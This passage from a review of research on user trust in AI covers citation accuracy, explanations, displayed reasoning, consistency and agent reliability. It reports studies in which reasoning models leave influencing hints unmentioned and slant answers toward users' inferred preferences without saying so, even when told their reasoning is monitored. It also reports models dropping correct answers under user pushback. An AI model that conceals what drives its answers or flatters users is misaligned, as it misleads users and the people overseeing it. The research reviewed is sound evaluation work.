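Other audits report better results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Petrova's *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (November 2026) reported an analysis of AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with its search results, in which about one claim in nine lacked support in the sources.

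Because the methods differ so much, these figures can't show whether citations have improved since 2023 or which product is best. To compare products, a team has to run the same questions and the same test on each.

Counting citations can't replace checking a model's answers. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 cited a source in 97.8% of its answers and was right 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cited a source in 84.7% and was right 93.7% of the time. Citation rate and accuracy were not significantly correlated across the six models tested, but six models are too few to rule out a correlation.

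### How sources affect users' decisions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether sources help users accept right answers and reject wrong ones. They first watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. Explanations, sources and contradictions all seemed to affect whether participants relied on an answer, so the researchers then studied these features in an experiment with 308 US adults.

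Each participant answered eight yes-or-no or two-option questions with help from an imaginary AI called Theta. Each of Theta's answers was either right or wrong, came with or without an explanation, and came with or without three clickable sources. Every participant saw each of the eight combinations in this 2×2×2 design once. The researchers took the explanations from ChatGPT and the sources from Perplexity. All the sources were real and relevant, and tended to be accurate.

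The last three columns of the table are calculated from the published rates. A sensitivity ($d'$) of zero means participants could not tell right answers from wrong ones.

| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | $d'$ | Participants' accuracy if Theta is right 50% of the time | Accuracy if Theta is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 44.5% | 62.7% |
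| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 51.5% | 74.2% |

When answers came without an explanation, adding sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant (p = 0.002). Adding an explanation raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Participants agreed with wrong answers almost as often when they had both sources and an explanation as when they had neither.

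The negative $d'$ values come from the choice of questions. Kim and colleagues wanted questions that people could not answer from memory, so they kept 12 that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly. The wrong answer to such a question often sounds more plausible than the right one. Sources only just overcame this bias, and participants still accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers. On easier questions, users might need sources less or more easily notice when an answer conflicts with them.

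Theta was also wrong half the time, far more often than a good product would be on most questions. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate system, showing both features would give right answers most often once the system was right more than about 57% of the time. Suppose the system is right 90% of the time and the harms are the same as before (nine units for accepting a wrong answer, one for rejecting a right one). Sources alone would then lead to about 85 units of harm per 100 answers and both features to about 87, a difference too small to favor either.

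### Who opens the links

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a source, and 45 clicked at least one on all four questions that included sources. Participants clicked a source in 26% of the cases where they could. Outside the laboratory, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

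When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not click. When Theta was right, the figures were 81.7% and 74.8%. Participants who clicked also spent about twice as long on the question (2.1 minutes compared with 1.1).

Participants chose whether to click, so these gaps don't show how much clicking helped. More careful people may click more often and also do better without clicking. Participants who clicked still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, although the sources tended to be accurate. Some may have opened a page without finding the relevant passage.

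Sources can also affect people who don't open them. In written comments, 29 participants said they had gone against Theta when it gave no sources, and one called missing links "a red flag". Participants saw some answers with sources and others without, so missing sources were easy to notice. Users would lose that signal in a product that adds links to every answer, right or wrong.

Participants were also less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, as 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those that had consistent ones. Kim and colleagues did not insert the contradictions,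 so differences between the questions could explain part of the gap.

### When citations are irrelevant

Kim and colleagues tested only good sources, but Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) also tested irrelevant ones in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*. In March 2024, 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, they saw zero, one or five citations per answer. The system found the citations by searching Google for the finished answer, but some participants instead got random links from other people's questions.

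Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raised trust, though their detailed results support this less clearly. Participants trusted answers with random citations significantly less than answers with relevant ones. The only direct comparison between random citations and no citations covered cases in which participants had checked the random links. Trust averaged 7.55 for those answers and 7.73 for answers without citations, which is not a significant difference.

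The design helps explain these results. Each citation appeared as a number, and participants saw the web address only by hovering over it. Until then, a random link looked the same as a relevant one. Participants checked citations on only 9.8% of the answers that had any, so most ratings came from people who could not have known whether the links were relevant.

Participants who checked a citation also tended to trust the answer less. Checking may have lowered their trust, or they may have checked because they already had doubts. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants who clicked rated Theta's justification lower, and the cause is similarly unclear.

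The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Ding and colleagues measured trust and did not record whether the answers were right. Kim and colleagues measured reliance and also asked participants how confident they were in their final answers. Without explanations, adding sources raised this confidence from 4.55 to 5.50 out of 7 when Theta was right, and from 4.92 to 5.43 when it was wrong, even though sources reduced agreement with wrong answers. That reduction probably depends on accurate sources, and neither experiment measured how bad links affect reliance. Unsupported credibility is also a concern in the chatbot logs that Biswas and Lin studied, where appeals to authority often came without any link.

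### Making citations easier to check

A user who opens a link may have to search a long page for one sentence. If an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, an error wastes 20 minutes, and a check catches half of all errors, then checking saves one minute on average. That doesn't justify spending two minutes to find the passage. Reading a quotation beside the claim might take ten seconds, which would be worthwhile even if it caught only a tenth of errors. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues on similar grounds that research agents should link each important claim to specific evidence and keep the effort of checking low.

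Newer models can reliably support their claims with exact quotations from a source. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) measured the share of a model's clinical claims that came with a nearby quotation matching the source word for word. It was 100% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 98.5% for GPT-5.4 and 98.3% for Claude Opus 5, but only 63.2% for the older GPT-4.1-mini. Software can check that the words match, so a product can catch invented quotations before users see them. A real quotation can still mislead if it omits context, such as quoting "the drug lowered blood pressure" from a sentence that continues "in mice".

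In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested a more detailed display with 26 NASA researchers and engineers. PaperTrail splits a chatbot's answer and the scientific papers behind it into separate claims and matches them. It marks claims in the answer that lack support and claims in the papers that the answer leaves out. The comparison version already showed the exact source passage when users clicked a highlighted part of the answer.

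Participants edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words on Mars exploration, using a different version for each. One draft compared four papers, and the other defended a paper against likely criticism. The reliance score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the participant made no more than trivial edits.

| Measure | Source passages | PaperTrail | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | Yes |
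| Reliance on the draft (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | No |
| Confidence in own edits and final text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | No |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | Yes |

PaperTrail made participants trust the AI less, but they kept about as much of its text. Time may explain this. The researchers suggested about 20 minutes per task, the system was slow, and more than half of the participants mentioned time pressure. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". With only 26 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate change in behaviour.

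The reliance score can't show whether participants edited the right sentences. Someone who corrected one serious error and left the rest alone would score close to 1, and so would someone who missed the error. The fall in trust doesn't show better calibration either, because the study did not test whether trust fell more for wrong claims than for right ones. Some of PaperTrail's warnings may also have been wrong, because a supported statement can look unsupported if the system misses a claim in a paper. In tests on two sets of scientific texts, its method for extracting claims found 62% and 88% of the reference claims.

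Because both versions showed source passages, the experiment didn't test whether quotations work better than plain links. It suggests that showing more evidence can harm usability more than it improves behaviour. Martin-Boyle and colleagues propose showing a simple indicator first and revealing the detailed claims and evidence only when the user asks for them or the question is complex.

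## Explanations and displayed reasoning

An explanation may show what led the model to its answer or give the reader something to check, and it can do either without the other.

### Three kinds of explanation

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she likes the look of laptop A, then asks whether to buy it or laptop B. The chatbot recommends A. Three things could count as an explanation of this recommendation.

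| Kind | Where it comes from | In this example | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | The model writes it for the reader | "A has the longer battery life" | Any user who asks |
| Displayed reasoning | The model writes it before answering, and the product shows all or part of it | A comparison of prices, weights and batteries | Users of reasoning models, often as a summary |
| Account of internal computation | Software reads the numerical activity inside the model | A sign that her remark about A influenced the choice | Researchers with access to the model |

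A user can get a justification from any chatbot by asking why it gave an answer. The justification is new text generated after the answer, and it may have little to do with how the model reached that answer.

Developers train reasoning models to write a long stretch of reasoning text before they answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of this text. DeepSeek R1, an open model, provides all of it. Writing the text improves a model's answers, but the text is not necessarily a record of how the model reached them. The paper cites experiments in which models gave correct answers after writing reasoning text that had no clear meaning.

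### How researchers test faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the answer. The full cause of an answer is usually unknown, so researchers add one influence themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a note that an expert favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably changed the answer, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. If the hint changes 200 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 50 of those cases, the faithfulness rate is 25%.

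Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), which Young describes in *Lie to Me* (2026). Their hints included answers attributed to an authority and worked examples whose correct options followed a pattern. These hints swayed the models on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but the models did not mention them in their explanations.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reasoning models acknowledge hints that influence their answers, using six kinds of hint. In the cases where a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so length is not a sign that the displayed reasoning is complete.

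Young tested 12 open models on 498 questions, using the same six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, so small differences between studies may only reflect how the cases were scored.

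Most of these acknowledgements did not appear in the final answer. In a keyword search, Young found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the answers. Young suggests that models suppress the information, but a short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of the working anyway. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that reasoning and answer diverged in 55.4% of 10,506 cases. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the most faithful model in Young's test, they diverged in 92.5% of cases, so a user who saw only its answers would have missed most of the acknowledgements in its reasoning.

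The newest of these tests uses hints that resemble ordinary personal data. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, asked 15 open models about matters such as a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each model also received evidence of the user's preferences, some in the user's message and some through a tool, as if an assistant had searched the user's email. The evidence either stated the preference or implied it.

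Gema and colleagues checked whether models that gave an answer matching the user's preference mentioned in their reasoning that they had decided to tailor it. All 15 models mentioned this less often when evidence of the user's preference came through a tool, with gaps of 8 to 77 percentage points. They also mentioned it less often when they had to infer the preference. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap between tool and non-tool evidence.

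Assistants that read a user's files or remember earlier chats could therefore slant an answer towards the user's politics without any sign of it in the reasoning. But some of the matches may have been coincidences. Each issue had two sides, and answers matched the preference only 43% to 58% of the time, averaged across models. A model that ignored the evidence would sometimes match the preference by chance and have no influence to report.

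Hint tests check for one known influence, so a high score doesn't show that the rest of the reasoning is accurate. Reasoning can still be useful when the score is low. For example, a user who reads "the user prefers A, so I will recommend it" has important evidence that her preference influenced the recommendation. But she can't rule out that influence just because the reasoning doesn't mention it.

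### What interpretability tools can offer users

Interpretability tools are meant to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether three such tools help to predict what a model will do. An explanation that identifies the real cause of an answer should also predict which changes to the prompt would alter that answer.

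In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing a function that returns a random whole number from 2 to 11. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts, usually 2 to 9. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names were probably the cause.

Karvonen and colleagues collected many such cases and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit would change the model's behaviour. Claude could read the conversation and, in some versions of the test, also consult one of three tools that described the model's internal activity in words or as labelled features. None of the tools improved its predictions, or those of GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely stated that one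 caused the other.

The same kinds of tools have helped researchers find hidden behaviour that others had deliberately trained into a model. But there is not yet good evidence that showing the tools' output would help an ordinary user understand why a chatbot gave a particular answer.

But users can run a simple version of the experiment. The woman choosing a laptop could ask again in several new chats, leaving out her remark about A. If the recommendation is B each time, her remark probably mattered. A product could automate this for important answers. Each of Karvonen and colleagues' automated investigations involved 5 to 15 experiments and cost about $1 to $2, or less than a tenth of that with a cheaper model.

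### How displayed reasoning affects users' judgement

Even faithful reasoning may not help a reader spot a wrong answer, and only a test with users can show whether it does. Palod and colleagues gave high school graduates maths, physics and chemistry problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every answer they judged correctly.

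The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five versions. One group saw only the answer. The other four each saw the answer with either the model's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, a case for the answer, or a case for and against it. The last column of the table shows sensitivity ($d'$), calculated from the published acceptance rates.

| Participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly | $d'$ |
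|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 0.16 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 0.57 |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 0.39 |
| Case for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Case for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 |

(The third column of figures comes from the paper's appendix, which agrees with the acceptance rates. The main text gives slightly different figures for some groups, including 53.8% for the answer alone.)

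Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Compared with the answer alone, the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. Sensitivity was as high with the full reasoning as with the two-sided explanation. The summary of the reasoning and the two-sided explanation both made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Only the one-sided explanation increased acceptance of wrong answers, by about 4 points.

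The researchers also report "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest among people who saw only the answer (47.3%), compared with 40.9% to 43.9% in the groups that saw an explanation. Palod and colleagues attribute the high figure to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, but they assigned people to groups at random, so the other groups should have had the same limitation.

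The groups are too small to rank the versions. The paper tests each of the other four versions only against the two-sided one, which makes 12 comparisons across accuracy and the two acceptance rates. Two are statistically significant. People who saw both sides judged more answers correctly than those who saw only the answer (p = 0.032), and accepted fewer wrong answers than those who saw the one-sided case (p = 0.017). Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for 12 tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.004.

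People accepted wrong answers 7.3 points less often when shown both sides than when shown the answer alone, but this difference, the most important one for overreliance, was not significant (p = 0.156). A study would need roughly 180 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, even if each person's judgements were independent. The results justify a larger test of two-sided explanations, but not a decision to replace displayed reasoning with them.

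A two-sided explanation may also contain little evidence. In the paper's example, the AI's answer is right, and the case against it lists mistakes a solver could make, such as getting a sign wrong, without identifying any in the actual solution. If a model writes similar warnings about every answer, readers may learn to ignore them, as they may with a fixed disclaimer.

User ratings would have favoured the riskiest version, the one-sided case. Participants said 83.0% of the time that it had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 72.4% for the two-sided case and 56.5% for the full reasoning. But a separate model had written the one-sided case after seeing DeepSeek R1's answer, so the case could not show how R1 had reached that answer.

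When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they did not, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Confusing reasoning may be a useful warning, though the groups were small and the problems may have differed between them. In *ReTrace* (2025), a test of ways to display reasoning, some participants similarly reported more doubt when a model's reasoning showed hesitation and rechecking, which a tidy summary could remove.

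Displayed reasoning can also make people defer to an AI when they have information it lacks. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants knew one important fact and were told that the AI did not. They still agreed with the AI 81.7% of the time when they saw extensive reasoning, compared with 77.3% when they saw none. Brief reasoning had almost the same effect (81.3%), whereas in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, longer explanations raised confidence in the answer.

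### Why experiments on explanations disagree

Many early studies found that explanations improved people's decisions, but in those studies the AI was usually more accurate than the people using it. An explanation that only made people follow the AI more often would therefore have raised their scores. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, removed this advantage by choosing questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants either judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test.

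On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, better than either alone. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer, they reached 88%, which was not a significant change. Explanations didn't significantly improve overall accuracy on the other two tasks either.

The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when that answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues later found the same pattern with chatbot explanations. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help. Explaining the two most likely answers instead of one made no significant difference, which is another reason for caution about two-sided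 explanations.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that explanations fail to reduce overreliance when checking them takes about as much effort as doing the task. Someone who has to read a paragraph of logic to check the answer to a logic problem may as well solve the problem or accept the answer without reading the explanation. An explanation should reduce overreliance if it makes checking much easier.

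In five experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's proposed route drawn on the maze. The drawn route reduced overreliance on the AI in large mazes, where finding the exit alone was hard, but not in small or medium ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" didn't help, because people had to trace each step themselves.

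The details fit this account. When Vasconcelos and colleagues coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong answer. Paying people 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct maze also reduced overreliance. In the earlier checking formula, the drawn route made checking easier, the blue colouring made a check more likely to catch an error, and the larger bonus raised the loss from missing one.

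In the maze experiments, every wrong answer came with a route that went through a wall, so a careful reader could always find the error. Explanations are often harder to check than this. A language model, for example, may support a wrong answer with a false fact that looks like a true one. The experiments show that an explanation can reduce overreliance when it exposes the error, but they do not measure how often chatbot explanations do so.

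### Explanations that let the reader check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Fok and Weld reviewed 29 tasks from earlier studies, looking for cases in which people and AI together did better than either alone. They judged that explanations allowed verification in five tasks, and all five showed this benefit. In the other 24, no study clearly showed that explanations produced it.

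This is suggestive, but it isn't an independent test, because Fok and Weld built their theory to explain these studies and decided themselves which explanations allowed verification. The claim may also be too strong. Palod and colleagues' participants mostly couldn't check the answers, yet seemed to judge them slightly better with the full reasoning. If that difference is real, signs of trouble in an explanation can help readers somewhat even when they can't verify the answer.

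Solving a sudoku may take half an hour, but anyone can check a finished grid without further explanation by confirming that each row, column and box contains every digit once. When answers are this easy to check, even an AI that is usually wrong can be useful. In Fok and Weld's example, a person who is right 80% of the time works with an AI that is right 10% of the time. If she can recognise its right answers and does the rest herself, she will be right 10% + 90% × 80% = 82% of the time.

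A small change to the question can remove this benefit. A route drawn through a maze proves that the maze has a way out. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a route to one exit isn't enough, because the reader can't see how long the routes to the other two are. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest route to each exit would help. Similarly, a chatbot that recommends laptop A over laptop B should show the same kinds of facts about both.

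A medical forecast is harder to check by any method. Suppose an AI gives a patient a 30% chance of returning to hospital within a year and lists his age and two previous admissions as reasons. A doctor can confirm those facts, but they don't prove that the figure should be 30% rather than 15%. His recovery also depends on things nobody can know yet. Even the outcome won't show whether 30% was right, since a patient with a 30% chance may or may not return. The doctor has to rely on the system's record with many similar patients.

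An explanation can expose a serious fault in an AI's prediction. If it shows that the AI diagnosed lung cancer from a mark outside the lung, the doctor has good reason to distrust the diagnosis. But a diagnosis can be wrong even when the reasons given for it are sensible, or right when they are bad. If the doctor rejects the reasons, she still has to make the diagnosis herself.

Whether an explanation helps depends more on the question than on the field. A chatbot that recommends 300 mg of a medicine for a child could explain that the guideline is 15 mg per kilogram and the child weighs 20 kg. A nurse can look up the guideline, check the child's weight and multiply. A paragraph about the medicine's safety record might sound more authoritative, but it would not help her check the dose.

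For a single decision like this, Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness matters less than verifiability. The arithmetic supports the dose even if the model reached 300 mg in some other way. Faithfulness matters more when the user wants to know what influenced the answer. The woman choosing a laptop can confirm that A has the longer battery life, but she can't tell from that whether the chatbot would have recommended B if she had not said she liked A.

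## Consistency from one attempt to the next

A user who checks an explanation learns about one answer. To learn what a product can do in general, she needs its results to be consistent, so that past successes and failures help her predict future ones.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose two AI systems, Steady and Erratic, each complete 80% of their tasks. Steady always completes the same 80 tasks out of 100 and fails the other 20. Erratic has an 80% chance on every task, whatever happened last time. The two would score about the same on one attempt at each task, but five attempts at each would show the difference. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed.

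| Measure | Steady | Erratic |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt | 80% | 80% |
| At least one success in five attempts (pass@5) | 80% | 99.97% |
| Success on all five attempts (pass^5) | 80% | 33% |

Users can learn Steady's limits. If its failures all involve scanned tables, someone who has seen a few failures can handle scanned tables herself and rely on the system for the rest. Erratic's failures have no pattern. Its users may work out that it is right 80% of the time but, like Ben in the first section, they can't tell which answers are right. Steady's advantage depends on its failures sharing a recognisable feature. If they are scattered among tasks that look alike, experience helps only with tasks the user has tried before.

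Erratic is better when someone can easily recognise a success. A programmer with a good set of tests could run Erratic until the tests pass. Even without tests, the majority answer from five independent attempts would be right about 94% of the time, though it would take five times as much computation. Neither method improves Steady. Repetition also can't undo an action such as a refund sent to the wrong customer, so the first attempt matters most for such actions.

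To estimate the two measures, a tester runs each task $n$ times, counts the successes $c$, and averages these figures over all tasks:

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\qquad\text{pass}^{\wedge}k=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The brackets give the number of ways to choose $k$ runs. If five of six runs succeed, 5 of the 15 ways to choose four runs leave out the failure, so pass^4 for that task is 33%, while pass@4 is 100%.

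### Why the same request gets different results

The most familiar cause of inconsistency is sampling, the randomness in how a model picks tokens. A setting called temperature controls it, and at zero the model always picks the most likely token. Changing the setting is easy where a provider offers it, but can make results worse. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) removed randomness from three open models that operate a computer by clicking and typing. The share of tasks completed on all three attempts rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. All three models still completed some tasks on only some attempts, perhaps because the computer did not respond identically each time.

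Answers can vary even at temperature zero because of how servers do arithmetic. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, a computer may evaluate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of its additions. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the texts diverge from there.

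Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes giving a Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

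That software is slower. In the lab's test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% with a later version. That version can also repeat a random choice if the developer supplies the same seed number. One user's request can slow down other users' requests too. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed repeatable output cut the server's speed by 56%, because all 11 requests in the batch had to use the slower method. *CoRun* (2026) achieved identical outputs with 15% to 324% more throughput than this kind of software, so the slowdown is shrinking.

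A team that runs its own model can decide whether the method is worth using, while a team that rents one depends on the provider. For most users the benefit is small. Both answers about Feynman's birthplace are correct, and requiring identical text is stricter than requiring equivalent results. The benefit also applies only when someone sends exactly the same request. LMSYS recommends the method mainly for debugging, when developers need to reproduce a fault a user reported.

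Rewording probably affects users more, since few people phrase a request the same way twice. Part of the problem is that instructions can be ambiguous. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote instructions to make clear what counted as success, the share of tasks completed on all three attempts rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5 and from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A product can get a similar effect by asking a clarifying question, though this takes the user's time. The gain might be smaller in practice, because the researchers took their clarifications from the scripts that scored the tasks, and a product has no such script showing in advance what its user will accept.

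The model itself can also change. Google withdrew Gemini 3.5 Flash and sent its traffic to Gemini 3.6 Flash before Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues could test the older model for *Humanity's First Exam* (2026). A product that used the older model would have started behaving differently without any change to its own code. Even a better model can cause trouble, because users have to learn its limits again.

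Teams can ask for a fixed model version where the provider offers one, and run each test several times on a new version before switching to it. They pay for the tests, miss improvements while they wait, and must switch anyway when the provider retires the old version. The tests have to use the product's own tasks because changes in consistency can vary by task. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) found in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* that Claude Opus 5.5 was more consistent than Opus 5 on command-line tasks but less consistent on a set of long professional tasks.

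### When the user objects

A model may also change its answer because the user doubts it. Users often check a chatbot by asking "Are you sure?", and *Not One Belief* (2026) cites earlier work in which that question alone lowered accuracy. A test has to count both the right answers a model gives up and the wrong ones it keeps, since a model that never reconsiders can't correct its mistakes.

In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) did this with four small open models. After each multiple-choice answer, the user objected: "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model could then write a reply before giving its final answer. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on 1,000 exam questions.

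| Longest reply allowed | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |

With the longer limit, the model corrected about 147 wrong answers and changed about 90 right ones to wrong. With the shorter limit, it usually had to stop before it finished reasoning, and the small fall in accuracy could be due to chance. A product that keeps replies short to save money may therefore prevent useful corrections.

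Whether an objection helps also depends on the model's initial accuracy. If the model corrects a share $r$ of its wrong answers and abandons a share $s$ of its right ones, objecting to every answer raises accuracy only when the initial accuracy is below $r/(r+s)$. For Qwen3-4B with long replies, that threshold is 76%, and its initial accuracy was 66%. A product that was right 95% of the time and had the same rates would lose about 11 percentage points of accuracy. But the rates change with the task. On an easier set of questions, the same model abandoned only 3.6% of its right answers, and objections raised its accuracy from about 86% to 90%.

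Larger models differ widely in which kinds of objection change their answers. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven commercial models on moral questions, comparing their replies with and without an objection from the user. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than without an objection. When the user mildly disputed the verdict without offering another, the difference was only 5 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with a difference of 13 points for the opposite opinion and 22 for the mild dispute. Across ten of the models, the rankings under the two kinds of objection were almost unrelated, so a team that tests only one kind may pick the wrong model.

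Models changed their verdicts far more often on questions where their repeated answers had already disagreed. Some of this is reasonable, since a moral question may have no right answer. On arithmetic questions, which do have right answers, Huang and Zhang found that one model redid the calculation and corrected itself, while another gave up correct answers without showing any work. Suggesting a specific wrong answer lowered the accuracy of every model in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026).

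In Lee's experiments, telling Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect. Altering its internal activity stopped it from abandoning right answers, but also cut the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. Both tests used short replies or none, so the results might differ when a model has room to reason. For now, a team's main options are to choose the model carefully and pay for longer replies.

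### How consistent agents are

Inconsistency matters more for agents because they carry out many steps and may act before anyone reviews the result. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines twelve reliability metrics in four groups, drawing on fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Group | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
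| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when tools fail, when data formats change, and when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and the Brier score, which combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm results when it does |

Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of a task's runs that succeed. With enough runs, Steady would score 1 and Erratic 0.36. An agent that failed every run would also score 1, so the metric needs to be paired with a minimum success rate. A pass^k target sets a requirement for both consistency and success rate.

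Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks, setting the temperature to zero where they could. Across 24 months of model releases, accuracy improved a lot but overall reliability improved only a little. Outcome consistency was low throughout, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to approach a task.

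Most models coped well with failed tools and changed data formats, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Calibration had improved in recent models. Discrimination, the degree to which confidence separates successful runs from failed ones, had improved on the customer service tasks but not on the general ones, so users may still be unable to tell from an agent's stated confidence which of its runs need checking.

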